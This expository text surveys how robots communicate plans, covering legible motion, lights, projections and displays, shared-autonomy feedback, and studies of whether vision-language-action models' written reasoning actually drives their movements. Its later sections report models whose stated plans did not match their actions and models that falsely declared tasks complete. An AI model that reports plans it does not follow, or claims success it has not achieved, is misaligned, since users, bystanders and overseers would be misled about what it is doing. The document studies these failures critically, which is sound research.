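Some designers of social robots, which are meant to keep people company or hold conversations, see value in a robot not explaining itself, and their argument draws on video games. *Civilization V*, released in 2010, at first hid most of the numbers behind the attitudes of the computer's rival leaders. The lead designer wanted players to treat them as leaders with some mystery about them, and a visible formula would have spoiled this. Later updates revealed some of the reasons for the leaders' attitudes. Similarly, a companion robot that describes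 how it generates its replies may lose the apparent character that made it enjoyable to talk to.

Too much information can also defeat its purpose. An explanation of sensors and software may confuse an older person with a poor memory, who may then refuse a robot that could have helped her. There is even an argument for deception in health care, where a robot might keep up a patient's confidence by concealing how ill he is.

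The argument from games is sound, but it applies only to explaining how a machine works. A robot can state its purpose without explaining its software, and saying "I came over to remind you about lunch" need not spoil anyone's enjoyment of its company. Players of a strategy game have also chosen to be mystified, and they can switch the game off and don't have to move out of its way, whereas visitors to a care home haven't chosen to be mystified by a robot in the corridor.

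Evidence also suggests that explanations can make a social robot more acceptable. *Effects of a Social Robot's Self-Explanations* describes tests of a robot whose behaviour was sometimes surprising or unwelcome. Every type of explanation, even a plain statement of the action, made people find the behaviour easier to understand and more desirable. A plain statement can therefore be better than saying nothing, although participants in the British survey, who were comparing such statements with real reasons, thought them almost useless.

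A robot should shorten its explanations for people who are easily overwhelmed. Someone with a poor memory may need to hear the robot's purpose more often, because she may have forgotten why it is in her room. Silence is easiest to justify when the robot is doing an ordinary task successfully. This was the only kind of situation in which Wachowiak's participants did not rank explanations near the top.

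Deceiving a patient is harder to defend. If the robot tells him that his walking has improved when it has not, he may try the stairs alone without the information he needed to stay safe. If he later finds out, he will also have reason to doubt the robot when it says it is about to take his weight.

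## Showing a plan through movement, light and displays

Speech takes seconds that a pedestrian may not have, and traffic noise can drown it out. A robot can also show what it is about to do by the way it moves, with lights or a screen, or by projecting its path on the ground. People also show where they are about to walk, mostly without noticing. *Unclogging Our Arteries* (Hart, Mirsky et al., 2019) describes an experiment in which two experimenters walked straight towards other pedestrians in a university hallway. When the experimenters looked where they were about to go, 30% of 43 encounters ended in a bump, a brush or a last-moment sidestep, compared with 49% of 73 when they looked the other way.

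### Legible and predictable movement

Suppose a robot reaches for one of two cups side by side, and a person across the table wants the other one. If the robot's hand goes straight to its cup, she can't tell for much of the way which one it will take. If the hand first swings out to the right, she knows sooner that it is going for the right-hand cup.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, defined this difference mathematically. Motion is legible if an observer can infer the goal from it quickly and confidently. It is predictable if it matches what she expects once she knows the goal. The direct reach is more predictable, and the swing to the right is more legible.

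Both definitions rest on a cost C, which represents what the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as the length of its path. The formulas come from Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*. The predictability of a path ξ is

Predictability(ξ) = exp(−C(ξ))

To score legibility, the robot needs a model of how the observer guesses the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that she reasons by Bayes' rule and thinks a path exponentially less likely the more it costs. When the hand has moved from its start S to a point Q, she gives each goal G the probability

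P(G | S→Q) = (1/Z) · P(G) · exp(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of getting from Q to G, P(G) is how likely she thought goal G was beforehand, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The fraction compares the cost of reaching G along the path taken so far with the cost of going there directly. A goal becomes less probable if the path so far would be a detour on the way to it.

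The legibility of the whole path is the average probability of the true goal G*, with more weight on the early part:

Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | S→ξ(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

A simple choice for the weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement.

### Reaching for one of two cups

Suppose two cups are 60 cm ahead of a robot's hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right. The robot wants the right-hand cup. At first, the observer thinks the robot is equally likely to want either cup. Each 5 cm of path adds 1 to the cost. Because the cups are equally far from the start, only the remaining distance from the hand to each cup affects her guess.

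Halfway along the direct path, the hand is 30 cm ahead and 5 cm to the right. It is 30.4 cm from the right-hand cup and 33.5 cm from the other, so the costs differ by 0.63. The probability of the right-hand cup is therefore 1 / (1 + exp(−0.63)), or about 65%. A path that bends outwards, passing 10, 15 and 15 cm to the right at the three points in the table, gives that cup a higher probability.

| Distance ahead | Right-hand cup, direct path | Right-hand cup, bent path |
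|---|---|---|
| 15 cm | 55% | 70% |
| 30 cm | 65% | 85% |
| 45 cm | 83% | 94% |

If the three points get weights of 3, 2 and 1, the direct path has a legibility of 63% and the bent path 79%. The bent path is only about 4 cm longer.

To find a legible path, the software starts with the direct one and repeatedly makes small changes that raise its legibility score. Nobody has to program the robot to exaggerate. With three objects in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is the direct path, because a bend either way would suggest one of its neighbours.

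### How much exaggeration people can follow

With two goals, the software can keep raising the score by swinging the hand further and further out. Anyone watching would probably think the robot was broken. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore put a limit, β, on the cost of the path.

In a test of seven limits (β) on a moving dot, 297 people stopped a video as soon as they thought they knew the dot's goal. Scores for speed and correctness rose until the limit reached 40, then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. They were more confident and more often right with a limit of 40 than with the direct path or a limit of 320. With a limit of 320, they were also more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither goal.

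An earlier experiment with 432 people compared one legible and one predictable path for a dot, a human arm and HERB, a two-armed robot. The legible paths scored 6.75 on speed and correctness and the predictable ones 5.73, a small effect on a scale where random guessing would score 2.5. People did not find HERB's predictable path any closer to what they had expected than its legible one. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people why, and each imagined a different movement. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The formula works only as well as the cost function matches what the observer expects, and strangers may expect very different things of the same robot.

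### Passing in a corridor

A pedestrian who meets a robot in a corridor needs to know on which side it will pass her, and has little use for its destination. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, compared communicating the passing side with communicating the destination in a hallway 2 metres wide. Forty-five people walked back and forth, sticking coloured labels on a board at each end, while a wheeled robot repeatedly came towards them. Each person met five versions of the robot.

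For every meeting, Goyal and colleagues calculated how close the two would pass if both kept their speed and direction. They then measured how long before the closest point this predicted gap settled above 0.8 metres. A longer time means the two sorted out how to pass each other earlier.

| What the robot's movement emphasises | Time (seconds) | Competence rating (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| The side on which the two already seem likely to pass | 1.63 | 5.75 |
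| The side that the person seems less likely to take | 1.16 | 5.66 |
| A side chosen at random beforehand | 1.22 | 5.05 |
| Nothing; it only avoids collisions | 0.28 | 5.05 |
| Its destination | 0.08 | 4.62 |

Emphasising the robot's destination did no better than emphasising nothing. The robot could only be going to the far end of the hallway, and the clearest way to show this was to drive straight down the middle, towards the person. Participants complained that the robot ignored where they were when it did this.

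A robot that moves aside early widens the gap even if the person has noticed nothing, so the times do not prove that people understood the robot's signals. The version with the longest time did 23% of the avoiding, against 9% for the version that emphasised its destination. When Goyal and colleagues asked participants whether they could quickly tell where the robot wanted to go, the answers did not differ significantly between versions. This may hardly matter to the pedestrian, since a robot that gets out of her way early is useful whether or not she understands its signals.

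Another 45 people walked the same hallway and met three of the versions while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. The time was 2.35 seconds for the robot that emphasised the emerging side and 0.81 seconds for the one that emphasised nothing, so the advantage was still there when people were distracted. Their ratings of the robots no longer differed significantly.

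Goyal and colleagues represent inattention by dividing the costs in the observer's guess by a number λ, which is higher for more distracted people. In the cup example, doubling λ lowers the probability at the halfway point from 85% to 70% on the bent path and from 65% to 58% on the direct one. A distracted person therefore needs more exaggeration to become equally sure.

### Body language, lights and text

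In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of signal on Spot, a four-legged robot. They showed 210 people online videos in which the robot was about to turn, set off, pass a pedestrian or meet one at a crossing. After each video, participants predicted what it would do next by choosing one of six answers.

| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
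| None | 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning or crouching | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Spoken phrase | 82% |
| The same phrase as text on a display | 88% |

Without a signal, people did slightly worse than random guessing, perhaps because they expected the robot to carry on as before, but they rated their confidence at 4.7 out of 7. When the robot signalled with body movement, they were right three times as often, but their confidence fell slightly, to 4.2. Confidence is evidently a poor guide to whether a signal works. When two signals contradicted each other, such as text indicating a right turn while the body turned left, people were no less confident than with no signal at all. A faulty display could therefore mislead people without making them suspicious.

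The videos showed the display enlarged and in clear view, but a pedestrian on a street may be behind the robot, without her glasses or unable to read the language. In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) compared how well people understood a wheeled robot on video and in person. They showed videos of the robot to 100 people, then repeated the test with the robot itself and 139 visitors to a science museum in Munich. The robot either used coloured light strips or carried a small humanoid that spoke, pointed and turned its head. People understood the humanoid better than the lights. Understanding was lower in the museum, especially for the lights.

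Lights can carry only a few distinct messages. In this test, a red pulse once a second could mean either that the robot had a fault or that something was blocking its path. The humanoid pointed at the obstacle and asked people to clear it. Schreiter and colleagues recommend lights for simple states such as faults, and speech combined with gesture for announcing turns. Their experiment compared the lights with all of the humanoid's signals together, so much of the humanoid's advantage may have come from the speech.

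#### Signals that nobody has learned

People do not automatically read indicator lights on a robot the way they read them on a car. *Interaction and Autonomy in RoboCup@Home and Building-Wide Intelligence* (2018) describes a test in a corridor at the University of Texas at Austin, where service robots and people kept stopping in front of each other. The robot used an LED strip to signal that it was about to change lanes, then moved to its left. Participants did not understand the signal, so it did not help them avoid the robot.

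The Austin researchers found that a person could learn what the signal meant, without an explanation, by watching the robot make one turn with its light flashing. But the robot must recognise that someone is new to it and find an opportunity to demonstrate the signal before the person needs to understand it. A delivery robot that meets hundreds of strangers a day would rarely have that opportunity.

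Hart and colleagues then tried a signal that people already know. They mounted a monitor on the robot showing a drawn head, which turned 16.5 degrees towards the lane the robot was about to take. The head turned when the person was 4 metres away. The robot itself began to turn only at 2.75 metres, which was too late for the person to react to the movement alone. People interpreted the head more easily than the LED signal. But the drawn eyes were not connected to the robot's sensors, so the turned head was no evidence that the robot had looked at a pedestrian, though she might take it that way.

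The design of the lights also affects what people think of them. In *External Human-Machine Interface on Delivery Robots*, a 2021 study, people gave designs with two flashing light strips an average rating of 5.7, compared with 2.5 for designs with one. The single strip's rating rose to 4.0 when the light swept along it instead, probably because a sweep, unlike a flash, has a direction. These ratings measure how much people liked the designs, which may differ from how well they would understand them in passing.

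### Paths projected on the ground

An external human-machine interface is a light, screen or projector that an automated vehicle uses to signal to people outside it. Yue, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces*, report that 97% of existing designs concentrate on whether the vehicle will give way. This suits a crossing, where pedestrians are deciding whether to cross. On a campus or in a square without lanes, they also need to know where the vehicle will go.

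Yue and colleagues designed a projector that shows a vehicle's path for the next three seconds on the ground in cyan and updates it as the vehicle responds to people. At the vehicle's top speed of 10 km/h, three seconds is about 8 metres. Eighteen people tried it in virtual reality, walking among several small vehicles with the projection, several without it, and a single vehicle with it.

When several vehicles were present, the projection raised people's ratings of safety and trust (both p < 0.001) and lowered their ratings of mental effort (p = 0.023). Without it, twelve participants described the task as mentally exhausting because they had to guess what the vehicles would do. Mental effort was lower still with a single vehicle that used the projection, but nobody met a single vehicle without it, so the experiment can't show how much the projection contributed to that lower effort.

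The projected path showed turns better than changes of speed. Seven people had trouble telling that a vehicle was slowing down or stopping when several projections were visible, and six wanted a sound to signal stopping. Eight felt that the cyan path invaded their space. A line on the ground shows pedestrians the vehicle's plan, but it can also look like a claim to that ground. Sunlight, bad weather and uneven paving would make the line harder to see than it was in virtual reality.

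### What machines in service show

Commercial machines tend to show more to their users than to bystanders. By 2024, the robotaxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, had screens that showed passengers the route and the road users the car had detected. A display on the roof showed a waiting passenger's initials to help her find her car, and could signal to pedestrians that the car was giving way. Passengers already know their destination, so the screen inside is most useful for showing them whether the car has detected a cyclist ahead, but the cyclist cannot see that screen.

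The patrol robot in Huntington Park showed people its role but not its route. Mark Chaney could judge a delivery robot's plan only from its swerves. 1X does not describe any way for NEO's owner to watch the robot's predicted videos.

### Showing users what the robot thinks they want

Some robots have to work out their goal from the person who is using them. Someone who steers a robot arm with a joystick may get help from software that guesses which object she wants and moves the arm towards it. This arrangement, shared autonomy, blends two commands:

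u = (1 − α) · u_h + α · u_r

Here u_h is the user's command, u_r is the software's, and α increases with the software's confidence in its guess. If the guess is wrong, the arm pulls towards the wrong object and the user has to work out why.

In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing users the software's guess helps. Twenty-five people used a game controller to steer a robot arm in two tasks, putting bottles and condiments on the right shelves and sorting recycling from a cluttered table. Each person did both tasks under six treatments and then chose a favourite for each task. Five of the treatments included help, and the same software made the guesses in all five.

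| Treatment | What the user saw or heard | Favourite for shelving | Favourite for sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick only, no help | Nothing | 4% | 8% |
| Help without feedback | Nothing | 8% | 4% |
| Sparse visual | A box around the object the robot thought she wanted | 24% | 48% |
| Rich visual | Boxes around all the candidates, with names and confidence scores | 52% | 16% |
| Sparse spoken | The object's name whenever the guess changed | 12% | 16% |
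| Rich spoken | Names and confidence scores of the likely candidates | 0% | 8% |

Belsare and colleagues had seven hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| With feedback, the robot's guess matches the user's real goal more of the time | Held in both tasks |
| Users make fewer corrections with feedback | Held in both tasks |
| Visual feedback helps users understand the robot's goals more than spoken feedback | Held (p = 0.001) |
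| Users trust the robot more with visual than with spoken feedback | Held (p = 0.001) |
| Users trust the robot more with feedback than without | Held only for sparse visual feedback in the sorting task |
| Users prefer rich feedback to sparse | Mixed: most chose rich visual for shelving, but sparse visual led for sorting |
| Users prefer visual feedback to spoken | Held in both tasks |

The feedback improved the guesses although the guessing software had not changed, so the improvement must have come from the users. Someone who wants the mustard and sees the box jump to a sports drink can steer more clearly towards the mustard before the arm has gone far. All four kinds of feedback improved agreement over help without feedback and did not differ significantly from one another, so showing the name or outline of one object was enough.

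Belsare and colleagues measured users' corrections by counting how often the software's guess changed during a trial, rather than by watching users' hands. They reasoned that only the user's steering could change the guess. A steadier guess is a good sign, but it shows only indirectly how much people had to correct.

Trust clearly rose in the sorting task, from an average rating of 4.56 out of 7 without feedback to 5.52 with a single box. It rose by a similar amount in the shelving task, from 4.40 to 5.28, but this increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Too much detail could be a burden. One participant liked the confidence scores while shelving but did not look at them while sorting, and another found that the long spoken feedback kept them from concentrating.

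The participants came from a university campus and practised every treatment beforehand. People with impaired movement, who would benefit most from such arms, might need different feedback. The result also depends on the user being able to correct the robot with a joystick, which a bystander can't do even if she learns that it has misjudged her intentions.

### Several people at once

A robot's movement has to be legible from where a person is standing. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, by Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, points out that earlier methods assumed an observer who could see everything. In the earlier example, somebody at the side of the table, looking along the line between the cups, would see the hand's swing to the right mainly as a movement towards or away from her, and she would learn much less from it than the person opposite.

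More recent software, including the planner in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026), takes several observers into account, but no path can suit everyone. A robot that moves left to let one pedestrian pass may move into the way of another. Words can also confuse people, because "turning left" means the robot's left, which is on the right of anyone facing it. A signal that the robot is giving way is riskier still. If the signal is meant for a man on one side of a crossing, a woman on the other side, whom the robot may not have seen, may also take it as an invitation to cross.

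A projected path avoids some of these difficulties because it marks the same piece of ground for everybody. But when several robots project their paths at once, people have to work out which line belongs to which robot. The participants in virtual reality found several projections harder to follow than one.

### The next movement and the reason for it

In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) separate legibility from explainability, which concerns the reasons for a robot's decisions. An arrow, a flashing strip or a bend in the path usually conveys only the intended movement, which is enough for two strangers passing in a corridor.

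When a robot is standing still, a light showing that it has stopped is not enough. In Pittsburgh, such a light on the delivery robot would have shown Emily Ackerman only what she could already see from the road, not what the robot was waiting for.

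## Whether the stated plan is the plan the robot follows

Robots that plan with formulas or goal-plan trees can explain themselves using goals that people wrote for them. Many newer robots have no written goals. A vision-language-action model, for example, is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers train it mainly on recordings of people operating robots or driving cars. Some of these models also write out reasoning in ordinary words before they move. A model can write fluently about a movement even if the text had little influence on it, so this reasoning may not be the explicit statement of plans that Arnold and colleagues call for.

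### From camera image to text to movement

Several leading systems of 2025 and 2026 write text before they move. *Benchmarking Physical Agency* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) gives the example of Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, which alternates between reasoning and action while it handles objects. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tests four such systems that drive cars: AutoVLA, ORION, and NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. The NVIDIA models write one sentence that gives a decision and its cause, such as slowing down because of speed bumps ahead. A second network then takes input from the network that wrote the sentence and generates the car's path.

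DeepThinkVLA controls a robot arm, and researchers can easily read and replace its text. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, describe how it works. The model has 2.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. It converts the camera image into a form that a language model can process alongside the instruction, and then repeats three steps:

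1. It writes its reasoning, a word or part of a word at a time. When the instruction is to turn on a stove, the text gives the positions of the stove, its knob and the robot arm, and ends "Turn the knob on the stove."
2. From the image, the instruction and this text, it generates the next ten actions all at once. Each action consists of seven numbers that control the arm and gripper.
3. The arm carries out the ten actions, and the model receives a new image and writes new reasoning.

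*DeepThinkVLA* (2025), which introduced the model, reports that generating actions one after another, as a language model generates words, lowered performance by 4.2 percentage points. In training, the model first learned to imitate demonstrations with reasoning attached, then practised by trial and error, with a reward for completing the task.

### Why the movement can bypass the text

A model of this kind works with two probabilities in turn:

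P(text, movement | scene) = P(text | scene) · P(movement | text, scene)

Here "scene" means the images, the instruction and any other input. The scene also appears in the last factor, so the network can produce the movement from the scene without using the text. If P(movement | text, scene) equals P(movement | scene), the text makes no difference to the movement, however sensible it sounds.

Ordinary training does little to prevent this. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, trained a robot arm's model to minimise

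L = 0.5 · L(text) + 0.5 · L(movement)

The first term measures how far the model's text is from a reference text, and the second measures how far its movements are from the recorded ones. Neither term compares the text with the movements. The reference text came from Google's Gemini model, not from the people who had operated the arm. Gemini derived the steps from a description of each task and used the video to find when each step ended.

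*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves a model's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For example, learning to describe scenes might improve a model's perception even if the model doesn't use the description it has just written to choose its action.

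Under a strict definition, a robot's reasoning is faithful only if it contains everything that determines the movement. Changing "keep lane" to "turn right" in the reasoning must produce a right turn, whatever the cameras show. Few robots could meet this standard, because the words "turn right" don't specify the shape of the corner. A more practical standard is that the text should determine what the robot will do, and the robot should use the camera images to work out the details.

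### Comparing the plan with the movement

The simplest test of a stated plan is to watch what the robot does next. On tasks from its training, Wu and colleagues' model always wrote a correct plan, and most of its failures were errors in movement. In one case the plan was to pick up a tin of soup, but the arm grasped the cream cheese.

Foutter and colleagues made the comparison on a much larger scale. They trained a driving model that writes a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre, and then generates a path. They used Gemini to judge whether these parts agreed in about 20,000 driving scenarios from Germany. The last column of the table also includes checks on the description of the scene.

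| Training after imitation | Manoeuvre fits justification | Path fits manoeuvre | Path fits justification | Everything fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 60.1% | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Reward for accurate paths | 95.5% | 73.6% | 59.1% | 43.4% |
| Reward for reasoning that matches an expert's | 97.4% | 78.3% | 64.8% | 57.5% |
| Rewards for accurate paths and for consistency | 97.3% | 82.5% | 71.1% | 61.4% |

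The manoeuvre almost always followed from the written justification, but the path often did not. Someone who checked only whether the text made sense would have missed most of the mismatches.

Gemini agreed with the majority of human judges in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. The version of the planner with the highest overall score was in effect trained to satisfy Gemini, which also judged it, because its reward for consistency came from a smaller model trained on Gemini's verdicts. This makes the score a little less impressive. That version's paths were also slightly less accurate than those of the version rewarded only for accuracy.

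Foutter and colleagues then used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's text was an appropriate response to the hazard in 16.9% of cases, and its path was in 15.4%. Both were appropriate, and the path followed from the text, in only 4.6%. In one scene the model wrote that it would yield to a cyclist but planned a path that steered without slowing down. If a car showed that text on an outside display, the cyclist might rely on it.

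The planner trained for consistency reached 7.6%, or about five scenes to Alpamayo's three, a difference too small to show much. None of the models had trained on AI-generated images, so they might do better with real hazards.

#### Checking the match before moving

Software can also compare the plan with the movement before the robot acts. Wu and colleagues' method, SEAL, generates ten possible movements for each step of the plan and simulates the result of each. A separate AI model, GPT-4o, checks the simulated results, and the robot carries out the first movement that achieves the step.

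With SEAL, the arm succeeded at 94% to 97% of familiar tasks. When the researchers changed the camera angle and background, its success rate fell to 45%, which was still more than 17 percentage points above the next best method's. SEAL also gives the plan influence over the movement, since a different plan would lead the software to choose a different candidate.

SEAL needs an accurate prediction of what each movement will do. Wu and colleagues got these predictions from the simulator in which the arm was working. A robot in a real kitchen would need a learned world model, and such models make errors.

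### Changing the plan

To find out whether the text influences the movement, researchers have to change the text and see whether the movement changes too. Even perfect agreement between the two would not show influence, because a model could work out its path from the images and separately write a sentence that fits it.

Trinh and colleagues tested DeepThinkVLA on ten simulated tabletop tasks. All ten share a scene, so the robot cannot tell from the image which task the person wants. They swapped the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning or both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 trials under each condition and counted how often the arm completed the original task.

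| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The model's own, with the wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | What the model writes for the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows have the same wrong instruction and differ only in the reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with the correct version raised success by 47.8 percentage points and improved all ten tasks, by 10 to 87 points. Nothing else in the model's input named the original goal, so the reasoning text must have guided the arm.

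The text did not fully determine what the robot did, though. Before the experiment, Trinh and colleagues predicted that the correct reasoning would bring the success rate to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but it was 38 points below normal. The model probably also draws on the instruction directly. Some of the shortfall may come from the conflict between the two texts, or from the way the researchers inserted the replacement.

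Other robot arms differ in how closely they follow their written reasoning. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people corrected a robot's written reasoning and raised its success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. They also cite a test in which GraspVLA received reasoning for one task and an instruction for another. It carried out the task in the reasoning 94% of the time and never carried out the task in the instruction.

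The type of training also seems to matter. The DeepThinkVLA paper reports that reasoning learned only by imitation did not protect the model when the simulated world responded differently to the arm's actions. Success fell by 32.0 points with such reasoning and by 31.6 without any. The paper concludes that reasoning becomes useful only when training also rewards the model for completing the task.

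#### Driving models

Manalu and colleagues edited the reasoning of their four driving models. A sentence about stopping for a pedestrian on a crossing, for example, became one about a clear road and no need to stop. Even a harmless change of wording can shift a model's path a little, so they also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

Δ = d(changed meaning) − d(paraphrase)

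Here d is the distance between the path after the edit and the path the model generated from its own text. In all four models, changing the meaning of the text moved the path much less than blanking out the cameras did. Blanking out the cameras is a demanding baseline, because a car that suddenly loses its camera input may do almost anything. But the edits reversed decisions such as whether to stop, which should change the path a lot.

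One reason for the weak effect is that the part of ORION that plans the path never receives the written text, only a list of numbers that the language model produces alongside it.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports a similar result from training driving models with some of their information missing. Leaving out the written reasoning made little difference to the quality of their plans, but leaving out the car's own motion and its route made a large one.

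A related test changes the scene instead of the text. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, ten of them built for driving, questions such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered well were no better at predicting the path the car should take in the changed situation. Most either overreacted or kept to the path they had predicted for the original scene.

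The difference between arms and cars probably depends on how much the scene shows about what to do. A car's speed, lane and route largely determine where it will be in the next few seconds. On the tabletop, ten different tasks were possible, and the model could learn which one to do only from words. In three other sets of tabletop tasks, where the scene showed more of the task, putting the wrong objects in the reasoning lowered success by only 3 to 6 points. If this is right, a robot's written statement of its task deserves more trust than its written reason for braking.

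Time pressure can also weaken the connection between a robot's stated plan and its actions. Writing out reasoning takes time, so some robots do it in the background while they move. *Fast ECoT* (2025) measures how much a robot's action would change if it had to act before finishing its reasoning. Actions generally depended less on the text when the robot reasoned in the background, probably because the text described a moment that had already passed.

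### Training an agent to act on its own messages

In *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (2022), Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz at DeepMind tried to build in the connection between an agent's reports about itself and its behavior from the start. They call a report correlationally faithful if the agent's behavior fits it, and causally faithful if changing the report changes the agent's behavior to fit the new version.

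A decoder, like the one that turned MuZero's hidden states into pictures, can be correlationally faithful but never causally faithful, because the agent does not use the decoder's output. Feeding that output back into the agent does not solve the problem, because the agent already has the same information in its memory and can ignore the output.

Causal Self-Talk gives the note to someone who needs it, an earlier version of the same agent. During training, the software sometimes replaces the agent's memory with one from earlier in the episode but keeps the current message:

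m′ = f(x, z, m_earlier)

Here x is the latest observation, z is the message and m′ is the agent's new memory. The agent now has to use the message to find out what it has forgotten. Roy and colleagues tried three ways of training it to do so. The agent could earn rewards while acting with the old memory, learn to reconstruct the memory it would otherwise have had, or learn to choose the actions it would otherwise have chosen.

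One test of the method used a simulated building with a central room and four outer rooms. Each outer room contains a duck with a nonsense name such as "dax" or "plork". The agent has to fetch a named duck, then starts again from the central room with a new instruction. The ducks usually keep their names between rounds, but one time in ten the names are shuffled, so the agent has to remember what it has seen and update that memory. Its message gives the room where it believes each duck is. If an experimenter edits the message to put the dax in a different room, a causally faithful agent told to fetch the dax should go to that room.

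Roy and colleagues report that Causal Self-Talk produced faithful explanations. Agents that only received their decoder's output were no more causally faithful than agents with an ordinary decoder.

The messages covered only four facts, which the designers had chosen in advance and could check against the true state of the building. The messages described the agent's beliefs but not its goal, which came from the instruction. A similar method might still help vision-language-action models. If training sometimes hid the instruction from the part that generates movements, that part would have to rely on the written reasoning.

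### Letting the user check the task

In Quartey's (2026) doctoral thesis at Brown University, *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, the robot instead plans from a statement that the user can inspect. His system, LIMP, uses a language model to translate a spoken or written request into a formula in temporal logic, so no programmer has to write the goal in advance. The formula can identify an object by its surroundings, such as a yellow cabinet above the fridge that is next to the stove. Vision models then find these objects in images the robot has already taken of the building, and planning software works out the route and actions.

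Before the robot moves, LIMP shows the user which objects it has extracted from the request and what the robot has to do with them, in order. A fixed procedure, not a language model, translates the formula into English, so the translation can't add anything that isn't in the formula. If the user corrects something, the language model interprets the request again. The planner works from the same formula, so its plan must satisfy the task the user approved.

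Quartey and his co-authors tested LIMP on 150 instructions in five real environments, without corrections from users. On instructions that combined a required order with descriptions of where things were, 79% of its plans met every requirement. Two systems that used language models without such formulas each reached 38%. LIMP did worse on loosely worded requests, such as one from a speaker who likes fruit and wants something suitable on the sofa. It succeeded on 76% of these, compared with 96% for one of the other systems. A formula seems to help most when people know exactly what they want.

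Quartey warns that a plan can satisfy its specification and still follow an interpretation the user never intended. LIMP's treatment of "in front of" shows how this could happen. The software works out this relation from the starting point of the robot's map, not from where the speaker is standing. A user who asked for the whiteboard in front of the toy would see the same words on the screen and approve them, even if the robot had chosen a different whiteboard. LIMP also marks the chosen objects on a three-dimensional map, where the user could spot the mistake, but the version Quartey tested did not let users correct it there.

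#### Predicting what an action should achieve

Another system in the thesis, PACTS, connects words to action during the movement itself. It generates a short sequence of movements together with the conditions it expects them to produce, such as "the robot is holding the book". In symbols, it learns

P(movement, conditions | observation)

as a single distribution. If a robot can pick up a book in two ways that lead to different results, a separate predictor might describe the result of one while the arm carries out the other. Generating both together makes such a mismatch less likely.

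Planning software uses the predicted conditions to choose the next skill, and makes a new plan if the latest predictions show that something has gone wrong. Quartey stresses that these conditions are still predictions. A robot that expects to be holding the book has not yet confirmed that it is, so "I should have the book in a moment" would be a more accurate announcement than "I have the book".

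### False, impossible and misunderstood plans

Suppose a robot says it will bring the blue cup, and its owner doesn't get the cup they expected. The statement may have been false because the part that controls the robot's arm was directing it to something else from the start. The statement may have been true, but the robot couldn't pick up the cup. Or the robot may have brought the cup it meant, while its owner was thinking of another one.

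These failures can look alike to an observer, but they need different remedies. Changing the text can expose a false statement. If the arm still reaches for the same object when the text names a different one, the robot isn't following the text. An owner who checks the task beforehand can catch a misunderstood request, but a bystander usually can't because she doesn't know what the owner asked for. Neither method helps when the robot understands the plan and tries to follow it but can't carry it out.

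Such plans are common even with the best AI models. Zhou and colleagues tested 13 systems on WorldLeague, their set of 60 simulated tasks in which robots search for objects, rearrange them and cope with changes. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, achieved the goal in 13 tasks, made partial progress in 12 and made none in the other 35. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol achieved nine goals and its GPT-6-Astra eight. No vision-language-action model achieved more than three.

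After each attempt, Zhou and colleagues asked the eight vision-language models, which choose the robot's movements through a control program, about the scene and what had happened. The models often understood the situation well, answering every question correctly in 347 of 480 attempts. But in 249 of those 347 attempts (71.8%), the model had made no measurable progress towards the goal, compared with 76.3% of all attempts. A model that answered every question correctly was therefore hardly more likely to have made progress.

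Some of the plans were physically impossible from the start. In one test, GPT-6.1-Sol could name an object and leave the details of the grasp to the control program. In 30 of its 52 attempts, the object was out of reach, though "I am going to pick up the box" would still have been a true statement of its plan.

Success at single movements did not guarantee success at the task. A model called Jev completed 95% of the movements it began, but the only goal it achieved was already met at the start. It could have announced nearly every movement accurately without achieving anything new for its owner.

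The models were also poor judges of when they had finished. They ended 279 attempts by declaring the task done, but had achieved the goal in only 41 of them. Some of these declarations may have been a way of giving up, since declaring the task done also ended the attempt. Still, a robot that announces a plan should probably also say how often it succeeds at that kind of task, and it should check the result with its sensors before reporting success.

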